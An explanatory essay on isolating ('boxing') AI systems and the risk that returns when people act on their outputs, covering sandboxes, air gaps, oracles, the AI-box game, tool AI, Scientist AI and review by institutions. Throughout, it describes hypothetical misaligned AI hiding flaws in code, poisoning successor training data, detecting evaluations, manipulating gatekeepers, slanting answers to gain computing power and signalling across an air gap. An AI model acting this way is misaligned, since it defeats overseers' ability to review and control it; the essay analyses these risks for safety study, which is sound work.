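# Risks from isolated AI systems when people act on their outputs

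## What it means to isolate an AI system, and how its answers still reach the world

An isolated, or boxed, AI system can affect the outside world only through the answers it gives to approved people. Its developers keep it off the internet and away from machinery so that it can do little by itself if it turns out to be faulty or hostile. The proposal was made when capable AI was hypothetical, and it usually concerned superintelligent systems, which would far exceed human ability in nearly every field. The worry was that such a system might be misaligned, meaning that it might pursue aims its developers did not intend. The literature also calls isolation boxing, containment or confinement, and *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) treats these as one idea.

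An isolated AI system can still affect the world through its outputs, which are any answers people can use, such as forecasts, designs, programs, proofs or recommendations. People act on an output when they do what it recommends or describes. For example, a doctor gives the drug, an engineer runs the code, or a ministry adopts the policy. How much danger comes from people acting on outputs is a separate question from whether the system stays isolated.

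### Degrees of isolation

Developers isolate AI systems in at least four ways, and each restricts something different.

A sandbox is a restricted computing environment in which researchers test what a model will do. When the model asks to run a program, the program runs in the sandbox, away from real systems and data. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models, publishes sandboxing software. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes isolation along three axes: which tools the model can use, whether it can break into the computer that hosts the sandbox, and which outside networks it can reach. Testers set each axis separately and may deliberately leave the network open. A sandbox contains the model's actions but doesn't restrict the text it writes to the researchers.

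Internal use restricts the users instead. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, describes a developer that makes a model available only within its own organisation, either for a while or for good. OpenAI had its model GPT-4 in internal use for six months before the public could try it. The arrangement keeps outsiders, criminals included, from putting questions to the model. It sets no limit on the model's connections, and these may even grow. Customers usually get a model with little access to sensitive data or infrastructure, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out, whereas a company might give its own model detailed data on users, or have it design AI experiments and write the code for them. (Some researchers draw the line elsewhere. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*,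 count any model that does privileged work inside a lab, even if the public can use it too. The narrower meaning suits a discussion of isolation better.)

Outputs from an internal AI model can easily reach the public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproven for more than 150 years. The proof became public without the model being released. Mills (2026) describes this case in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* and quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

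An air-gapped computer has no wired or wireless connection to outside networks. The air gap keeps remote attackers out and stops a program from sending anything over a network. People still move data across it by copying files to a USB drive and carrying them over, as TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* explains. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock et al., 2016) lists some weaknesses. Developers may accidentally connect the machine while working around a technical problem. A program could also, at least in theory, signal to an outside receiver by adjusting its computations so that the hardware emits radio waves. An air gap also does not prevent the system from tampering with the hardware it runs on or with the results of its own tests.

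An oracle is an AI system designed only to answer questions, not to run errands or operate tools. Bloom and Multicore, in *AI Boxing (Containment)*, add to their definition that even showing people text carries some risk. An oracle limited to a few multiple-choice options would have little room to persuade anyone, but Babcock and colleagues class this restriction as heavy containment, their term for measures that severely reduce a system's performance or usefulness. Light containment, by contrast, takes a developer about as much effort as adopting a software library.

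The four measures restrict different things, so a developer can combine them. For example, a developer could run an oracle on an air-gapped computer and let only three employees ask it questions. That is about as strict as isolation can get if someone is still able to read the answers.

### Three ways isolation can fail

The barrier can break, the person in charge can open it, or people can act on the answers while the system stays inside.

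A technical breach is a break in the barrier around an AI system. Software barriers have a poor record. For their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues searched a public database of security flaws and found that every major sandboxing and virtualisation product they looked at had suffered a critical vulnerability within the previous two years. AI agents reached outside systems during tests in 2026, in one case after AISI had deliberately enabled internet access. Breaches are a problem for security engineers to solve, and a perfect barrier would prevent them.

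A perfect barrier would not help against persuasion, because somebody still has to control an isolated system and decide what leaves it. The literature calls this person the gatekeeper. In 2002 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky set out to show that a gatekeeper is a weak point. He played the AI in a private text chat of at least two hours with another person, who played the gatekeeper. If the gatekeeper had not agreed to release the AI by the end, Yudkowsky would pay $10 in the first run, in March, or $20 in the second, in July. Both gatekeepers agreed to release the AI, and neither they nor Yudkowsky have revealed what he typed.

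The later record is more mixed. In his essay *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky describes three more games for larger stakes. He won the first and lost the next two. According to Bloom and Multicore, another player, Justin Corwin, ran 26 games and got out in many, but not all, of them. Yudkowsky calls his own results strictly anecdotal, which seems right because the players were few, the transcripts are secret, and a human played the part of the AI.

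The game also tests less than people tend to assume, because its rules leave out everything that happens once people use an answer, including any chance of finding out that the answer was bad. Under the rules that Yudkowsky wrote down after the second run, the AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily lets the AI go. A gatekeeper who accepts a blueprint for a nanomanufacturing device has not lost, even though a real AI could obviously use the device to escape. The AI player also dictates the result of any test the gatekeeper runs, so a gatekeeper who asks for a cancer cure cannot report that it killed the patients. These rules make sense for a game about persuasion. Yudkowsky suggested a variant in which a Trojan horse gift would count as a win, with a third party as judge, but left it to others to try.

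Isolation can also fail without a breach or a release, when people act on the system's answers. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares imagine a system that may talk only to one person, Alice. Its developers hope to get miraculous new technology through her. Alice builds what the system designs, and in the process does many things she doesn't fully understand. By then, in their telling, the system has Alice's arms and legs. Their point applies even if the system doesn't manipulate Alice, though readers often take it as a claim about manipulation. Yudkowsky and Soares do think a clever enough machine could probably manipulate any gatekeeper. But Alice never opens the box. She is doing the job her employers gave her, and the more useful the system is, the more of that job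 consists of carrying out its instructions.

### Three kinds of harmful output

Acting on an output can do harm for quite different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason.

Sometimes the output is wrong by accident. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* describes research which found that following such advice would, on the whole, move people closer to the saving, spending and investing that standard economic models recommend. But the advice handles sudden changes in income poorly, so a family that has just lost a salary could follow it and keep spending too much. A better model or a second opinion might correct the mistake.

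A misaligned system may instead have shaped the output to cause harm. For example, Charnock and colleagues describe how a misaligned model that helps with AI research inside a lab could insert exploitable vulnerabilities into code, manipulate safety research, or poison the data that will train its successor. The vulnerable code does harm once an engineer approves and runs it. Reviewers sometimes catch harmful code. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported that during AISI's test in the summer of 2026, an AI agent submitted harmful code to people outside the institute, and the human reviewer identified it as harmful and rejected it. One rejection is weak evidence that review works, since reviewers cannot report the harmful code they miss. Deliberate flaws could also be harder to spot than honest errors, because a capable misaligned system could put them where reviewers are least likely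 to look.

A correct output can also be dangerous. A working design for a more contagious virus could kill people after a single laboratory accident, even if the scientists who asked for it only wanted a vaccine. An accurate description of a security flaw in widely used software can help a maintainer patch it, but an attacker who reads it first could exploit the flaw. Checking such outputs for errors gives no protection because they contain none. Isolation gives some protection by limiting who can query the system, but Charnock and colleagues note that insiders could still misuse a highly capable internal model with no one outside the company to oversee them.

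### Why evidence from ordinary chatbots bears on isolated systems

Most of the evidence on how people treat AI answers comes from ordinary chatbots, which run over the internet and serve anybody. It bears on isolated systems because in both cases a person reads text and then acts on it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, observe that many of the risks from an unreliable or misaligned system depend on human judgment, since the system has to get people to adopt its conclusions or follow its advice. The Spectator recounts a case in which a chatbot persona called Big Sis Billie convinced an elderly man in New Jersey, through conversation alone, to come and meet her in New York. He fell in the dark while hurrying for his train and died after three days in intensive care.

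An experiment on pensions comes closest to the conditions of an isolated AI system. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 employees in South Korea to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven investment products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each participant then saw either an aggressive or a conservative portfolio that AI models had recommended, and could revise their allocation. About 81 percent did, and 95 percent of those moved toward the recommendation, on average about half of the way. Overall, about 37 percent of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into participants' final choices. Both recommendations were fixed, and participants never communicated with either model. An air-gapped computer could have printed the same recommendations, and there is no obvious reason why people would have treated them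 differently.

Conversation may have more influence. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a British trial with 2,302 participants. Of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75 percent reported two weeks later that they had followed its advice. The figure was still 60 percent for severe problems and high-stakes recommendations, according to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*. These results are self-reported, and some participants might have done the same thing without the advice.

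A study with real money found much less influence. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants (572 in the final sample) decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with a chatbot, some with another person, and some with nobody. They preferred the chatbot's advice to the human's, but neither changed how much people gave. The two studies differ in more than the stakes, so this result doesn't establish that real money makes people immune to advice. Still, people can like advice without acting on it, and the advice can do harm only if they act.

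The inference covers only harm that passes through a reader. Evidence about AI agents that browse, send messages or run code by themselves does not carry over to a system that can do none of this. A larger problem is that the older arguments concern superintelligent systems and the experiments do not. Mills reports that even the unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI have yet to surpass human intellect in virtually every field. One researcher told her that models that really are smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", but no experiment with today's chatbots can confirm or refute that prediction.

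A gatekeeper would also presumably have training, time and a reason for suspicion, which most chatbot users lack, so the figures above are not even a safe minimum for what a stronger system could achieve. The quiz experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that what might matter most is whether people find out the right answer. People discussed science, logic and probability questions with a chatbot that in some groups argued for the wrong answer every time. When they learned the right answer after each conversation, they came to follow the always-wrong chatbot only 21 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for one that was always right. When they didn't, the always-wrong chatbot kept persuading them 48 percent of the time, and they trusted it no less than the reliable one. A gatekeeper who can quickly test each answer is in something like the position of the people who learned the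 right answers, while one who asks for things nobody knows how to test, as Alice does in the older arguments, is in the position of those who didn't.

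## The case that isolation and human judgment keep the risk low

An isolated AI system can affect the world only with a person's cooperation. The case for isolation is that this person has time to think, can ask somebody else, and can refuse. Nobody gets that chance with a system that acts directly. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals for keeping advanced AI safe, cites the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden plunge in American share prices to which rapid automated trading contributed, as a case of machines doing harm before a supervisor could react. If the trading programs could only have printed recommendations, brokers would have had to place every order by hand, and the falling prices would have given them good reason to stop.

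Isolation limits scale as well as speed. An AI agent on the open internet could run as many copies of itself as it can find computers for, which is one reason Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, fear such agents. An isolated system has only the computers its developers gave it. Bengio and colleagues call the range of things a system can do its affordances. Their example of someone with none is a patient with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but cannot act on the world. They point out that an AI system in a sandbox still has some affordances because it interacts with its operators.

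Isolation also lowers the risk by preventing a system from observing how its plans unfold. Complex plans usually fail without feedback. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, made this point against people who hoped to design a benevolent superintelligence and then switch it on, but a hostile plan has the same weakness if it depends on several people. The system has to predict how each of them will react, it gets information about the results only if somebody types it in, and one suspicious person can stop the plan. This is a good argument about plans with many steps, but it is weaker for a single harmful design, which somebody needs to build only once. It also gets weaker with use, since people who find a system helpful will tell it how things went and ask what to do next.

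### Confinement as a first line of defence

The researchers who have studied confinement most closely recommend it without much enthusiasm. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) reviews methods of controlling an oracle and concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that a system that didn't know humans existed would be less likely to manipulate them, though it could do fewer kinds of work.

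Sotala and Yampolskiy value confinement as a first line of defence in case a research team unexpectedly produces artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above the human level in a wide variety of fields. Such a team would probably have spent little on security, but its system might still be limited enough for cheap, easily installed confinement software to hold it. Against a truly superintelligent system, they report, most authors consider outside constraints useless. On that reasoning, confinement suits today's models fairly well but will become less suitable as models grow more capable.

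They also worry that such software would make teams complacent. A team that runs basic confinement procedures may feel it has done its duty, even though procedures added to a finished system are much less reliable than ones planned from the start.

A bigger problem is that people may stop judging the advice for themselves. Sotala and Yampolskiy expect oracles to become authorities, because the people they advise may lack the time, motivation, intelligence or confidence to check what they say. They cite an older warning about APACHE, an expert system that advises doctors. As doctors came to trust it, it might become common practice to act on its recommendations automatically, and a doctor who disagreed would find it increasingly hard to say so. Fear of blame could also lead people to defer. Officials already follow procedures to the letter so that nobody can fault their judgment, and following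 an AI system's recommendations would give them an even better excuse.

The warning about APACHE is a prediction rather than a finding, but it could come true even if the machine is neither hostile nor very capable, as long as its advice is good most of the time. People might also rely on a confined system so heavily that nobody is willing to reset or change it, which would leave them with little practical power to refuse its advice. A developer could watch for overreliance by planting wrong answers among the real ones and counting how many its staff catch.

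### Tool AI

Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought it was a mistake to start by imagining a dangerous AI kept in isolation. He was criticising the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that wanted to give a superintelligent AI goals compatible with human ones. He thought this plan had a more than 90 percent chance of ending in disaster, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument that the system was safe. He wanted developers to build tools instead.

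Karnofsky's model was Google Maps, which considers possible routes, scores them on things like distance and traffic, and displays the best one. The user can take that route, change the settings or ignore it. A tool and an agent both begin by calculating, from a fixed set of data, which action would maximise some quantity. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool shows the user a summary of the calculation, including the action's likely results and other actions that scored well. The tool is not instructed to maximise the quantity in the real world, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect trickery, although a tool might misread a question and rank the wrong option first. He thought AGI in this form would be "far more safe" than an agent. It would not be a prisoner, because it would not want anything. On this view, the safety comes from the machine not acting on its calculations,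 and isolating the computer adds little.

Most drivers can judge a route at a glance, but a summary of why a certain protein would cure a cancer has to leave out almost everything the program considered, and the program must select what to include. If it selects whatever users find most convincing, it is already choosing words for their effect on the reader, which is what Karnofsky wanted to rule out. Sotala and Yampolskiy report Yudkowsky's reply that an oracle might choose a plan beyond human comprehension, in which case its designers would have to make it explicitly safe anyway.

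Karnofsky also expected that programmers could separate calculating from acting, as they can in most conventional software. Nobody writes such a separation into the workings of a large language model. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) that a model which learns to imitate human writing plausibly learns to imitate human drives as well, and that training on people's ratings rewards answers for their effect on the raters. One familiar result is chatbots that flatter their users. They only display text, as a tool should, but training has shaped that text to please. Karnofsky acknowledged that some routes to AGI might rule out a tool mode, but argued that most of those routes would rule out carefully designed goals too. His comparison between the two approaches may therefore still hold even if tools are less safe than he thought.

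A newer version of the case is based on what a system can do and how well people can control it, rather than on how the program works inside. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, uses the term tool AI for systems that don't combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, and that people can control in proportion to their capability. He would make developers who combine all three properties strictly liable for harm, and offer legal protection to those who build more limited systems. An isolated oracle could be very general and very intelligent without combining all three, since it has almost no autonomy, but a user who does whatever it recommends supplies that autonomy.

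### Scientist AI

In 2025, AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system designed to have no goals. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. Scientists could use the system in their research, and AI researchers could use it to work on safer superintelligence. It could also serve as a guardrail for AI agents by estimating how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and blocking the action if the probability is too high.

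In June 2025 Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the design. SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025) reported that it had 15 staff and $30 million, enough for about 18 months. In July 2026 LawZero released the paper by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, a formal safety case. Later that month LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the core components at scale. The design is therefore still a research project, and the case for it is mostly theoretical.

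Bengio and colleagues want to train an AI so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences, whereas earlier work on oracles tried to contain a finished superintelligence. Their training data would present most sentences as claims that somebody made, with details such as the source and date, and only measurements, proofs and the like as established facts. If an AI character in a novel begs a technician not to switch it off, the predictor is trained to explain why an author wrote that, not to beg. Developers must not reward or select any version of the predictor because of what happened after people used its answers. Once the system is in use, a guardrail withholds an answer if the estimated risk of releasing it exceeds the risk of saying nothing by too much.

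The main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If a huge number of predictors were set up at random and grouped by how far their answers were from the honest ones, R would be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the factor by which training could increase the share of dangerous predictors within a group. With invented values of one in a billion for R and 1,000 for C, the probability would be at most one in a million.

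Bengio and colleagues prove the inequality under stated assumptions, but they only argue that R and C are small. R should be small because the harms they consider would require many consistent false reassurances across many questions, which a random predictor would almost never produce. C should be small because training never rewards the predictor for bringing about the harm, so training could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. The argument about C seems more fragile, since it concerns how real training behaves and nobody has yet trained the full system.

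Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their safety case covers only harm from hidden goals in the predictor itself. It does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or people who deliberately use accurate answers to do harm. It also excludes harms that could easily result by chance from one mistaken prediction. That last exclusion is a serious gap for an isolated system, because a single bad design may be enough to cause harm if somebody builds it. Bengio and colleagues also specify what the data preparation must achieve but do not provide a completed algorithm for it, although the rest of the argument depends on that step.

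Even a perfect Scientist AI could form an agent together with its user. Bengio and colleagues conceded in 2025 that a user could ask it how to achieve some goal, such as building a dangerous new weapon, follow the answer, report what happened and ask again. The system would remain isolated and have no goals of its own, but the user could pursue the weapon more skilfully with it than alone. Bengio and colleagues list technical guardrails, security around the use of the system, and law as remedies, so a design meant to be safe in itself still relies partly on institutions.

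### Trials, regulators and courts

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rely much more heavily on institutions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over a long period. The accompanying slides distinguish invention (a new language model, say) from innovation, which turns the model into a product such as a code editor, and from diffusion, in which people take up the product and adapt to it. These happen at different speeds. They argue that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, diffusion lags decades behind what the technology can do, because institutions, organisations and regulators limit how fast it spreads.

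Applied to isolated systems, this argument relies for protection on the many people who handle an output after it passes the gatekeeper, rather than on the gatekeeper. Suppose an isolated system proposes a new drug. Chemists have to make it, and toxicologists test it on animals. Doctors then try it on volunteers and patients, a regulator examines the results, and other doctors decide whether to prescribe it. If it injures people anyway, they can sue. Any of these people can stop the drug or make it costly to sell, and none of them has to trust the AI system or understand its reasoning. This is an advantage over tool AI, which depends on a summary that a person can follow. A trial measures a drug's effects on patients in the same way whether an AI system or a human chemist thought of the molecule, so safety depends far more on the trial than on the system's isolation.

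Critics reject the comparison with older technologies. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 response to the essay, argues that superintelligent AI would bring changes of a different order. The blogger Scott Alexander had already made some of the same points in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, incoherent. If they are right, inspectors will mostly have to catch ordinary mistakes, but if they are wrong, some outputs might come from a system that is trying to get past the inspectors.

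Trials and certification exist mainly to catch honest error. Biology determines an ordinary drug's side effects, and a large trial will find the common ones. Even so, if none of 3,000 participants suffers a particular harm, the true rate could be as high as about one in 1,000. A designer who knew the trial's length could aim for harm that appeared after it ended. Similarly, Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution while it ran, and the cars passed for years. AI models have also shown some ability to detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour, according to research that Bengio and colleagues cite in the safety case.

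Isolation makes this kind of deception harder, at least in medicine. To hide a harmful effect in a drug, the system would have to predict the body's response over years without running its own experiments, and nobody has shown that any system could. Hiding a flaw in software is easier, because the flaw can stay inactive until the software receives an input that no tester tried. The institutional argument is therefore stronger for drugs than for code, even where both go through review.

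Many outputs never go through review. Regulators can slow down only what people submit to them, and much of what people do with AI answers needs no licence. Most people who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o in the British trial, for example, reported following its advice. A developer that uses its own model to write code for the next one may not have to show that code to anyone outside the company. Someone who wants to build a weapon will not apply for approval. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about slow diffusion concerns safety-critical fields, where the law usually requires permission, and offers little evidence about other uses.

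Liability reaches further than regulation, since a court can hear a case about a product that no regulator ever saw. But it works mostly by making companies afraid of having to pay damages, so it gives a company reason to be careful about harms that a victim could trace back to it and that it could afford to pay for. A slow harm with many causes may be too hard to trace, and a pandemic would do more damage than the company could pay for.

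Isolation could help fill the gap in review, because everything an isolated system produces leaves through a few approved people. A developer could agree to send certain outputs, such as biological designs or code for its next model, to outside reviewers before anyone used them. The reviewers might still miss a flaw that a capable system had hidden on purpose, but they would at least see the design before anyone built it.

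## The case that useful answers bring the risk back

Outside reviewers can stop a bad design only if they can find its flaws. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people could find the important flaws in a superintelligent system's inventions. They conclude that isolation protects people only until someone uses the system's output.

### The argument and its premises

Yudkowsky and Soares put the argument informally on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies. It comes down to four premises:

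1. An AI system that cannot affect the world at all is safe but useless.
2. Developers want superintelligent AI because they expect large effects from it, such as a cure for cancer or a revolution in engineering.
3. An isolated system can have such effects only through people who carry out steps they do not fully understand.
4. People who carry out a system's steps without understanding them serve as its hands.

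If all four are true, developers lose the safety of isolation by using the system for the purpose they built it for.

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine burying an AI system's computers in a dozen metres of concrete and letting nobody near them. The system would hurt no one, but it also couldn't help cure any diseases. To benefit from it, the developers have to ask it for something, and a request to invent a new technology gives the system a great deal of influence even if the answer reaches only one person.

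In their example that person is Alice. Suppose (the details are invented) that she asks for a soil bacterium that would let wheat make its own fertiliser. The system prints a genome, and Alice tests the bacterium on wheat in a greenhouse. She notices forty genes that resemble nothing in any database, but when she removes them the bacterium dies, and she can't follow the system's explanation of what they do. The harvest is very good and she has no evidence of a problem, so her employers start selling the bacterium to farmers.

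The computer is still in its sealed room, and nobody has tricked Alice into letting it out. But she and her employers have put those forty genes in fields all over the world, so whatever the genes do over the next ten years, they will do there. She could have insisted on a design she fully understood, but she or a colleague could probably have come up with that design without the computer.

MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, an essay by Yudkowsky, makes this last point in general terms. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was formerly the Singularity Institute, which Karnofsky criticised.) Yudkowsky argues that if people can foresee every effect of a system's plan before carrying it out, the system must be much weaker than they are in that field. He compares a superintelligent system's designs to an air conditioner in the thirteenth century. People then could study an accurate drawing of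 one and still not understand why the air came out cold, because the machine relies on physics they didn't know.

They could have built it and felt the cold air, but side effects are much harder to notice. The engineers who introduced CFC refrigerants around 1930 knew exactly why the air came out cold, yet chemists didn't work out until 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which nobody had designed them to do. Alice would be looking for side effects in something she understands far less well, and if the system is misaligned, it may have hidden them.

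### What gets out before anyone builds anything

The philosopher David Chalmers had made a related point in 2010. He considered creating advanced AI inside a simulated world from which nothing could leak, an ideal he called the leakproof singularity. In a passage that Sotala and Yampolskiy quote, he objected that a system that is useful or even interesting to people must have some effect on them, and that they must at least be able to observe it. As soon as they observe it, information has passed from its world into theirs.

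This is a sound argument against perfect isolation, but it does little to establish the size of the risk. A researcher also receives some information by learning only that a program has stopped running, and it's hard to see how that could do much harm. It's easier to see how the genome of a new bacterium could.

Researchers could also benefit from a system without building anything it designs, by watching it in its simulated world to find out whether it was safe to release. This was one of the purposes Chalmers had in mind. Yudkowsky also argues in his essay that a system that understands its situation can choose its visible behaviour to deceive the people watching. The researchers would then release a dangerous system believing it was safe, which might do more harm than any single design.

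Alice is also a favorable example of an operator, since she is careful and means well. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom considered operators who make mistakes, work in a hurry or want power for themselves. A hurried operator might skip the greenhouse trial because a rival laboratory is about to publish. An operator who wants power is more worrying, because even correct and honest answers to his questions can do harm. The risk from identical, equally isolated systems could therefore vary greatly depending on who is allowed to question them.

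### Oracles as authorities

People can also stop deciding for themselves whether to follow the advice, as in the older warning about the medical system APACHE. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, counts this among the ways an AI could gain the power to act autonomously. In this scenario, the AI ends up effectively in control without leaving its confinement or lying to anyone.

Sotala and Yampolskiy add a military example. Some robots try to detect hostile snipers and point them out to soldiers. If the soldiers have come to trust the robot, one could say that they are carrying out its orders, and that giving the robot its own gun would only remove the formality of a human pulling the trigger. That seems too strong, because a soldier who looks where the robot is pointing and sees a child at the window can hold his fire. His part in the decision is more than a formality, provided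 he has time to look and is willing to overrule the robot. Researchers have measured how often people overrule machines in practice, especially in medicine.

An oracle with slightly wrong aims could do more damage if people treat it as an authority than if they double-check its advice. Sotala and Yampolskiy give two examples of how an oracle's aims could distort its advice. An oracle whose goal is to answer accurately might slant some answers so that people give it more computing power, accepting a few errors now for better accuracy later. An oracle whose goal is to answer as many questions as possible might manipulate people into asking it easy ones. Neither goal involves hurting anyone, but a ministry that had stopped checking its oracle's advice might still be misled into buying computers it didn't need.

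A more recent version of this worry doesn't require the machine to have aims of its own. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* quotes an abstract by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, who argue that people could eventually lose their influence over society even if AI improves only in small steps and no AI system seeks power. This would happen because machines would become more competitive than people in almost every role, including decision making. Isolation slows this down, since a system with three approved users can't take over the work of a whole economy, but it offers less protection if those three users run a government.

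The number of people who defer to a system may matter a great deal. In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022), eight safety researchers at the AI company DeepMind gave their personal views on Yudkowsky's claims. One thought that a text-only system advising many people who tend to defer to it would probably be enough for a takeover if its developers weren't very careful, though they doubted it would happen in the way Yudkowsky imagines. A strictly isolated oracle doesn't have the many users in this scenario, but its advice could still reach many people if its few users passed it on.

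### A worked example

A calculation can show how use, review and isolation interact. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose that people want to adopt 1,000 designs a year from isolated systems, and that 1 in 200 would do serious harm. That makes five harmful designs a year. If reviewers catch 90 percent of them, the average number that get through is:

1,000 × 1/200 × 0.10 = 0.5 a year

Now suppose that the systems shape their designs to pass review, so that reviewers catch only 50 percent of the harmful ones:

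1,000 × 1/200 × 0.50 = 2.5 a year

If each design independently carries the same small risk, the chance that at least one harmful design gets through in a given year rises from about 39 percent to about 92 percent.

An air gap changes neither figure, because the designs reach the reviewers whether or not the computer has a network connection. At most, it could make it harder for a system to learn what reviewers tend to miss, and only if nobody tells the system which designs they rejected. The catch rate can fall even if the system isn't hostile, because a developer that trains it on reviewers' decisions rewards it for whatever they let through, including flaws they overlooked.

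If a hostile system submitted five harmful designs in a year, however, and reviewers had an even chance of catching each, they would have only a 1 in 32 chance of missing all five. After catching one, they could switch the system off, assuming they could tell sabotage from an honest mistake. A more patient system might submit only one harmful design in the year. Reviewers would miss it half the time, so an average of 0.5 harmful designs a year would get through, the same as for honest errors under good review. But the system could have chosen that design for the damage it would do, so counting harmful designs can make the risk look smaller than it is.

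The developer could also use the systems less. If reviewers catch only half of the harmful designs, adopting 200 designs a year instead of 1,000 would bring the average back down to 0.5. The developer would lose four-fifths of the benefit, assuming the designs are equally valuable. To adopt 10,000 designs a year at the same level of risk, it would need reviewers who caught 99 percent of the harmful ones.

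### How far the argument reaches

Yudkowsky and Soares write that once you let an AI system affect the world in order to use it, "you lose the safety in the process". Their premises support the weaker claim that there is a tradeoff between use and safety, but not that every use is equally dangerous. An isolated system can affect the world whether people ask it to improve a bus timetable or to design a machine that copies itself. But if the timetable is bad, passengers will complain and the bus company will go back to the old one.

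Proponents of this argument could reply that nobody would build a superintelligence just to write timetables, and that with the requests people care about, one bad design might be enough to cause serious harm. This reply is reasonable if the system is misaligned and nobody can check its output well enough, but it is much weaker if either condition is false.

Whether people can check the output is the more disputed of the two. Yudkowsky claimed that no output people can check would be powerful enough to save the world from other, unaligned AI. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, called the claim that people couldn't verify such proposals "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He argued that in practical research and development, checking a solution is much easier than finding one in virtually every field. The DeepMind researchers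 were divided about Yudkowsky's claim. One rejected it for Christiano's reason, and another because it assumes that a single decisive act has to save the world.

Christiano is surely right that people can often confirm that an invention works, as anyone can feel whether an air conditioner cools a room. But Yudkowsky and Soares want to know that an invention does what its designer says *and nothing else*, and the history of CFCs suggests that experience with the first kind of check is little evidence that people can do the second. The DeepMind researchers were more sympathetic to Yudkowsky, largely accepting that people can't foresee all the options a powerful AI would consider. One strongly agreed that people can't judge an output's real-world consequences by inspecting it. Another mostly agreed but thought that people might be able to evaluate the reasoning behind the output instead. That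 would help Alice only if the system's stated reasoning were its real reasoning.

Many other disagreements about AI seem to depend on this one. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* traces the differences between its author's views on AI and Christiano's to Christiano's assumption that verifying solutions is generally easy. If the author grants that assumption, most of Christiano's other conclusions follow.

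Mathematics is the clearest case in which people can check an answer without trusting or understanding its source. In a debate with the researcher Richard Ngo, quoted in *Pivotal acts from Math AIs*, Yudkowsky conceded that if a machine-readable proof of some theorem were enough to save the world, he would drop other lines of research and pursue that one. He thought it might be much easier to build a system that was superhuman at formal proofs without being an agent. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* suggests that even an unaligned system in a box might safely solve mathematically specified problems through interactive proofs, in which a weak checker questions a powerful prover until it would almost certainly have caught a false claim.

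But most of what people want from advanced AI, including Alice's bacterium, isn't a theorem. A correct proof can also be dangerous. *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* itself proposes using such a system to attack widely used forms of cryptography and to find unknown flaws in software. Even if a computer confirmed every line of the result, the people who held it could use it to read other people's messages.

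The second condition is that the system is misaligned. If the system's goals match its users' goals, Alice's ignorance is much less alarming. Patients don't understand most of what a surgeon does to them, but the surgery usually helps them. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an aligned superhuman AI could in principle produce good outcomes. They reject the hope of getting good outcomes from an unaligned one by putting it in a box. But a developer that relies on alignment is no longer relying mainly on the box for safety.

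Nobody knows how likely misalignment is in systems that don't exist yet. In an interview with Wiblin, recorded in December 2025, Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI safety at Google DeepMind, expected researchers to see the problems coming. He thought they could already make progress on the underlying difficulties, such as how to oversee a system more capable than its overseers. He and Wiblin also discussed why success at aligning current models isn't strong evidence about superhuman ones. If Shah is right, developers will have some warning before they have to trust designs they can't check, but it will help only those who are prepared to stop.

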